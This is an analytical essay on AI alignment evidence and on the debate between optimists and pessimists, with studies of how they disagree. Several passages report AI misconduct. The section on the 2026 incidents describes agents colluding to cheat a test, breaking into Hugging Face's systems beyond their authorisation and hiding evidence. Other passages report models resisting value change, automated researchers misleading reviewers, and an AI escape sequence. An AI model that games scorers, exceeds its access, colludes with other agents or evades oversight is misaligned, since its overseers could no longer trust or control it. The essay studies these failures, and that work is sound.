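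Developers also can't reliably tell from a value's description how training a model to follow it will affect the model's other values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examined these effects for 66 values and found that patterns of activity inside the model predicted them significantly better than the wording of the values did. A company that publishes an admirable list of values therefore hasn't shown what training on that list will produce.

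### Whether models have values at all

These experiments measure behaviour, and a model could behave well or badly without having anything as stable as a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer.

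Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no consistent ranking. A model that answered at random would produce a circle like this for a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so for less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to treating a gamble as worth the average value of its possible results, as a rational planner would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

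Some of the rankings were morally troubling. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, as one would expect from Häggström's argument about the stability of goals. But most of the larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force.

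Nobody designed these rankings, so the study supports the worry that training produces values by accident. It is weaker evidence that models pursue those values, because the models only answered questions about imaginary events, mostly by choosing A or B. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

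Researchers have to compare what a model says with what it does to find out whether it acts on its moral judgements. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had Claude and GPT-5.5 write pairs of scenarios that allow this comparison. In one pair, a hospital's average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and it will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, unless the average is under 30. When asked what Dana should do, a small open model called OLMo-3 consistently chose reporting the true figure. When told that it *was* Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

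In about one in five of the scenarios that tempted OLMo-3 most, it usually took the action it had judged wrong. The gap between its judgements and actions may have been wider because it could reason before judging but had to act immediately. Across all the scenarios, when the models had to both judge and act immediately, temptation raised the chance of a wrong action by only two or three percentage points in the two models that showed an effect. An operator's order to take the wrong action had a much larger effect, shifting the choices of all these small models towards that action by 50 points or more.

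Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a model from the same base model. Under pressure, Meta's model acted against its own judgement, while the test detected no such effect in Ai2's. Both models had the same initial training on human writing, so the difference must have come from the later training.

Better moral reasoning only sometimes comes with better conduct. When Reblitz-Richardson had Meta's model think about what was at stake before acting, it chose the wrong action less than a third as often as when it only restated the situation. But when he tested scenarios in which obeying a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, thinking about the stakes made OLMo-3 and an OpenAI model more likely to obey. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 moral dilemmas and found that reasoning made their justifications more coherent but could move their choices further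 from most people's.

Larger systems show the same gap between judgement and behaviour. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded that the AI systems it tested knew that cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that the gap widens sharply when models act on their own instead of answering questions. A good answer to a moral question is therefore poor evidence of how a current model will act, whether or not the answer is sincere.

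### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The behaviour had started in May, when, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

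By July about 1,200 agents were using a message board of this kind to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from an outside investigation by METR and the safety group Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

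Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation found, however, that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents also tried to hide the evidence of their cheating, though Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. OpenAI says the effort didn't improve their scores.

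Some agents recognised that they were doing wrong. One reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and stopped, but resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. The agents that drove the incident also used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Meta's small model had behaved better when it reasoned more because the researcher had asked it to think about right and wrong, whereas these agents were mostly thinking about how to pass a test.

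OpenAI traces much of this to training. It had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and during one training run complex cheating earned rewards and became more common. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. The July agents resemble those models more than they resemble the toxic persona.

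People at OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigators couldn't assess this because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic has reported similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

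### The case that alignment is tractable

The researcher Quintin Pope said in a 2023 debate that alignment had "been basically solved" by RLHF and by training models to imitate people. He acknowledged that some unknown facts about machine learning could prove him wrong, but thought alignment was probably fairly easy. Shapira published the transcript this year in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*.

Optimists of this kind think evolution is a bad guide to AI training. Natural selection shaped brains only indirectly, by selecting genes. Those genes built a brain with some rough drives, which then learned most of what it knew from a lifetime of experience that selection didn't control. AI developers choose the experiences, and training directly changes the network after each one. If evolution could have changed our ancestors' brains every time they wanted something other than more descendants, people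 might have turned out very differently.

Liron Shapira, Pope's opponent, replied that someone studying animals a million years ago would have seen fish swim and beavers build dams, but would never have predicted that a species would go to the Moon. In the same way, people who study today's models may miss what a much more general intelligence would do. The analogy is a fair warning about forecasts, but it doesn't show that training would lose its influence over such a system.

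Pope's side is right that developers have far more control than evolution had. Training on a few thousand examples can make a model malicious, and training on a few hundred can undo this. But that control helps only if developers know what they are rewarding. OpenAI's training directly shaped its July agents, and some of the behaviour it rewarded was cheating.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for optimism. The researchers, two of whom work with Anthropic, had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, power-seeking and flattery. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve on the result. For all ten faults, the best method also worked on a test the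 agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't fair, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so companies could afford to run many agents.

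In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is a small version of what many optimists hope will happen, with each generation of AI helping to align the next.

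People already knew how to measure the faults in these experiments, and the agents didn't always remove them. In two runs on flattery, they closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score, but a few had tried to mislead the reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility. On questions where people can't easily check the answer, AI research could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that nobody notices, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. A company would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe.

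Companies' own assessments of their models are mixed. OpenAI reports that its models' scores for good traits have risen steadily from o3 to GPT-5.5, but that openness to correction is still a relative weakness. This weakness is important because developers who can correct a model can recover from mistakes about its other traits. OpenAI also says its models are over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the July test when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It cites no published study in which outsiders confirm this, and the improvement comes from the added instructions and software, so the model's goals may be unchanged.

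### Why both sides cite the same evidence

Pessimists see the July incident as a small version of what they have long predicted. The agents had a trivial goal, yet they sought access, passwords and computing power, as instrumental convergence implies. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group. Optimists point out that the agents weren't hostile to people, that some refused to take part, and that OpenAI could identify what had gone wrong in training.

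Both descriptions are accurate. The incident counts against Pinker's view that engineers build in safety as they go, and against the view that an AI must have strange or malicious goals to be dangerous. It doesn't show that the fault is hard to fix.

In the experiments, two models with the same knowledge behaved differently because of their later training, which supports the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. But models seem to learn from human writing to group good traits together and bad traits together. This counts against the strong form and should make decent goals easier to produce, provided that developers reward the right things.

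A superintelligence might not resemble these models, though. Present systems get most of their ideas of good and evil from people. If companies rely increasingly on reinforcement learning over long tasks, rewards may come to influence a model more than human writing does. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive training of that kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a model with their training kept most of its good behaviour after being trained to give bad medical advice. But they compared it with a model that had no reinforcement learning at all, so they can't say which part of their training helped.

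Human judgement also becomes less reliable as the work gets harder. People can recognise a rude answer or a false medical claim, but they may miss a subtle flaw in a plan that no human could have written. As Yudkowsky argues, a very capable system could also behave well because it calculated that it couldn't yet win against humans, a possibility that no test of a weaker model can rule out.

Bad behaviour might not carry over to more capable systems either. The July agents misunderstood how their test worked and trusted strangers' instructions, mistakes a more capable system might not make. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. If optimists are right, those models should also hold back in situations the training didn't cover. If pessimists are right, the targeted behaviour should disappear but the same disregard for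 limits should return in other forms, especially in more capable models.

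## How the two sides have argued, and what studies of the dispute found

Optimists and pessimists can describe the July attack accurately and draw opposite conclusions from it, so more facts alone may not settle their dispute. To find the premises behind the disagreement, researchers have analysed public statements and had opponents argue with each other for weeks.

### What podcast guests disagree about

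*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, then broke the guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their versions and made the final decision.

The models sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about what causes what, value judgements and definitions. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated.

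Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. They then used models to judge whether one person could hold both views in each of the other 9,182 pairs. The views were judged incompatible in 82% of pairs. The figure was only 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships, so optimists and pessimists contradict each other far more often about existential risk than about those topics.

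The models then identified the premises on which each pair clashed. A clash counted as a *root* if it didn't depend on any other, so settling it might also settle others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the opposed arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |
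| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but only two-fifths of the premises. Koçak and colleagues conclude that people mostly disagree about what AI will do and how, and much less about what they want. That would be encouraging, because evidence can change forecasts more easily than it can change values.

Across all the topics, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. Many probably thought it was too obvious to say that extinction would be bad. But a speaker might also leave out a value that an opponent would reject, and then the models' version of it was a guess.

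### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One comparison is between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun told Fridman that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can manage them by developing AI gradually. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of them fundamental. One was about whether AI will improve gradually. LeCun expects systems as smart as a cat before systems as smart as people, with engineers adding safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep learning and eventually modify themselves. Four other disagreements depend on this one, including whether AI safety is more like a jet engine, which engineers made safer over decades, or a perpetual motion machine, which cannot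 be built. The other two fundamental disagreements were about whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people can rely on finding countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies, when a single failure might be final.

Both men treat extinction as unacceptable. Their conclusions would be compatible in most fields, since an airline can manage the risk of a crash without guaranteeing that no plane will ever crash. The conclusions conflict over AI because Yampolskiy thinks the first serious failure could kill everyone, which is probably the premise most worth arguing about.

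### What they said about takeoff

An appendix to the study groups the arguments by the chain of cause and effect involved. It lists 21 optimistic lines of reasoning and 35 pessimistic ones about how quickly AI could become powerful enough to decide humanity's future. Ten optimistic guests saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Two said the necessary chips and data centres take years to build, which would give society time to respond. One pointed out that science already improves itself, yet needs exponentially more resources to keep progressing at a steady rate.

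The most common pessimistic argument was that technology is advancing faster than human wisdom and oversight. Nearly as many guests argued that an AI able to improve itself would escape control, or that AI would advance faster than safety work.

Only one optimistic guest relied on diminishing returns, which are central to economists' models of takeoff, so the podcast debate is a poor guide to the strongest evidence on either side. The most popular optimistic premise also goes out of date quickly, since a guest who saw no path to superintelligence in 2019 might see one now.

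### How far to trust the method

Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 of the summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 lines of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. But they worked from model-written summaries, so they couldn't notice anything the summaries had left out. They checked only how the models extracted arguments. For the later step, in which models decided where two speakers disagreed, the paper reports how often the models agreed with one another, but that agreement could reflect shared mistakes.

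The sample is also limited to guests chosen by one host, whose show leans towards science and technology. The study pairs guests who may never have spoken to each other and who sometimes appeared years apart. A real conversation might have cleared up some of their clashes. Koçak and colleagues don't judge which premises are true. Their percentages describe how people argue on one podcast and aren't weighted by the quality of the arguments.

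### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct method, *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment, which brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Philip Tetlock, whose research on forecasting Pinker cited, was a co-author.

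According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

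At the start of the discussions, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussions contributed little to even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

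The organisers asked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Knowing the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A single question can rarely do much more than that. In the institute's example of a fairly informative crux, someone starts at 25% and thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate falls to 6.2% if it happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by those odds, the two results average 25%, as they must, because anyone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate should have lowered it already. In a matching example, a sceptic's estimate rises from 1% to only 3.4% after alarming news. Two people that far apart would need a lot of surprising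 evidence to agree.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI were a poor crux for both groups. So even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, that may do little to settle the argument about extinction.

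For both groups, a very informative question was whether people they respected would change their minds. Group members might simply be deferring to those people, but their response could also be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. The institute thinks the second explanation is more likely.

Despite their different headline figures, both groups saw around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

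Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration in other fields rarely report a clear winner either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) found that the usual result was a deeper understanding of the problem, though it covered only scholars who had completed a collaboration. The AI experiment involved only 22 people and took place before most of the evidence in this dispute existed. The July attack on Hugging Face resembles the real-world demonstrations that the sceptics said would shift their views, so it would be useful to ask the same people again.

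### What the surveys measure

Expert surveys usually produce figures between those of the two groups, but the surveys often cover different events. The magazine New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of a 5% chance that superintelligence, if built, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Median estimate |
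|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, if people build superintelligence | 100 years | 5% |
| Concerned participants | Extinction or an extreme collapse lasting at least a million years | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics | The same | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | Extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being | 1,000 years | 40% |
| Sceptics | The same | 1,000 years | 30% |

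The institute counted a collapse only if the human population stayed below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled billions of comfortable people wouldn't count, although it would be an existential catastrophe on the broad definition. The two sides disagree much less in the last two rows, which cover a broader list of disasters over a much longer period. The sceptics are therefore not very hopeful about AI. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

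The 5% figure is three years old, and experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in forecasting its effects on society. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that when experts and superforecasters disagree about catastrophes, the experts are more likely to be wrong. Superforecasters learn whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic when their questions resolve, while an expert on a disaster that has never happened may get no such feedback. The paper also notes that people who give a high estimate for one catastrophe tend to give high estimates for others, even when the dangers seem unrelated, which could reflect general pessimism.

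This is a reason to take the sceptics seriously, but good results on questions that resolve within a few years don't show that someone can forecast the first superintelligence. Another explanation for the link between estimates is that anyone who thinks governments respond badly to danger should expect more trouble from AI, pandemics and war.

Public polls can mislead in a different way, because people who give a low estimate of the risk from AI may not think AI is safe. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* mentions a British poll in which 61% of those who put the risk below 1% gave as their reason that something else would destroy civilisation first.

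### Doomsdays that never came

Sceptics often point out that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. LeCun similarly argues that whenever a new technology has brought new dangers, people have found countermeasures. The sceptics in the institute's experiment also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

The concerned group pointed to different past cases, noting that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both sides reasoned from history, and their choice of cases largely determined their conclusions.

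Past failures also support less confidence than people suppose. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened in *n* similar cases as 1/(*n* + 2). After 100 failed predictions of doom, the next would have about a 1% chance of being right. Reaching the sceptics' 0.12% by this rule alone would take more than 800 failures, even ignoring the fact that nobody would be around to record a success. A record of failure is a good reason to distrust a prediction that comes with no argument, but if there is an argument, the record is only a starting point and people still have to examine the argument.

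### Who has to prove what

The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and requires extraordinary proof. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on the developers instead. He compares guaranteeing safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. If neither side can prove its case, the outcome of the argument depends on whose standard people accept.

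*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has an example that helps explain the deadlock. A die has a star on one side, and three other sides might also have stars. There is firm evidence for only a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, and that a single probability can hide it. Andreessen's standard amounts to acting on the lower number, and Yampolskiy's to acting on the higher one.

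Andreessen's rule is sensible for deciding what to believe, but people deciding what to do also have to consider what happens if they are wrong. A company that wants to take an irreversible step should have to provide stronger evidence than one that can withdraw its product. Anyone who wants to build superintelligence therefore has a heavy burden of proof, though they don't have to prove that nothing could go wrong, which would be impossible. Those who want a permanent worldwide ban also have some burden, because a ban could be hard to reverse.

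### Many steps or many routes

The concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. Sceptics can make catastrophe look unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of everything that has to go wrong, while pessimists can make it look likely by listing all the ways it could happen.

Luuk, for instance, describes a rapid catastrophe as a chain of six conditions, from the creation of a superintelligence to its misuse of power. He doesn't assign probabilities, but if each condition had a 70% chance of holding given the earlier ones, all six would have about a 12% chance of holding. That figure covers only this route to disaster. Luuk shows that the six conditions together would be enough for a catastrophe, but a slower one could still happen without them.

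Suppose there are five such routes. If they were independent, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be about 47%. But if they all begin with somebody building a superintelligence, they aren't independent, so the chance falls to about 42%, and adding more routes can never raise it above 70%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster is sound if disaster requires every step and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Counting routes to disaster is sound if they don't all depend on the same doubtful premise, but most routes in this dispute share the doubtful premise that training fails to give AI good goals.

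### Opponents' motives

Peter Thiel was among the first to warn that fear could lead to harmful regulation of AI. New Humanist points out that this warning was easy to dismiss because he had invested in several AI companies. People question pessimists' motives too. One podcast guest attributed talk of extinction to prominent men in science who fear losing their status as the smartest people around. Others say that companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors or to get rules that keep out competitors. Six pessimistic guests blamed the lack of precautions on complacency or denial.

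People can easily find a motive for almost any statement about AI. According to New Humanist, Dario Amodei sees a 10–25% risk that AI will cause a disaster for civilisation as a whole. A critic can call this advertising for a powerful product. If Amodei had said 0.1%, the same critic could have called it an attempt to avoid regulation. Since the critic could find a motive for either estimate, having a motive gives no reason to believe that either is false.

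Motives matter when people cannot check a claim themselves, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. But Thiel's argument about regulation is public, and anyone can judge it without knowing what he owns.

### Claims that nobody could test

Andreessen also told Fridman that arguments that AI could cause human extinction make no testable predictions and are closer to religion than to science. In his own interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a fairly specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet, hides its escape and improves itself on unmonitored computers. In September, Alexander listed Pinker's failed predictions and made a similar complaint about sceptics, that they can replace each failed forecast with a new one.

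The complaint is fair about the final prediction, since nobody could confirm human extinction afterwards, but the steps leading to it can be tested. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems this year, which is evidence for the early part of Yudkowsky's sequence. The agents showed no sign of aiming to kill anyone, so the later part remains untested.

Andreessen's charge would be justified against someone who took bad behaviour by AI as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that the AI was pretending. It does not fit the concerned participants in the institute's experiment, who said they would worry less if METR's evaluations still hadn't found the dangerous abilities by 2030. Sceptics should be equally willing to name a result that would worry them more, and those in the experiment did.

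### Why moral truth rarely comes up

Some optimism depends on the idea that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists this as a reason not to worry, but people rarely say it in public debates. In Koçak and colleagues' catalogue, the nearest argument comes from four podcast guests, who claimed that real intelligence involves weighing many goals and that an AI able to destroy the world could also reason about ethics.

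Unless the AI had learned to care about people from its training, that claim probably requires something close to the strong form of moral internalism, though it can sound like common sense about intelligence. A guest who said this openly would have to defend a disputed theory of ethics to an audience that came to hear about computers. Many guests may not have noticed that they were relying on such a theory.

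The podcast study would probably miss this. None of its five types of premise is specifically for claims about the nature of morality. "There are moral truths" would count as a fact, and "greater intelligence leads to better goals" as a causal claim. A disagreement about ethics could therefore be counted among the 40.1% of roots that look like disputes about how AI works. None of the study's 107 topics is about whether moral truths exist. Filling in unstated premises wouldn't reliably help, because the models could complete the argument with a simple claim about intelligence.

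Koçak and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their method, which doesn't separate disputes about what counts as evidence from disputes about AI itself. For example, the models classified Andreessen's complaint about untestable claims as a disagreement over facts.

The institute's participants had eight weeks to raise the question of whether moral truths exist, but the organisers asked for questions that would resolve by 2030, and no event by then will answer it. Some of their disagreement about how often AI would develop lethal goals might come from different views of morality. Researchers could test this by asking people whether an AI that had learned nothing from humans would come to see killing as wrong, and whether that would stop it from killing.
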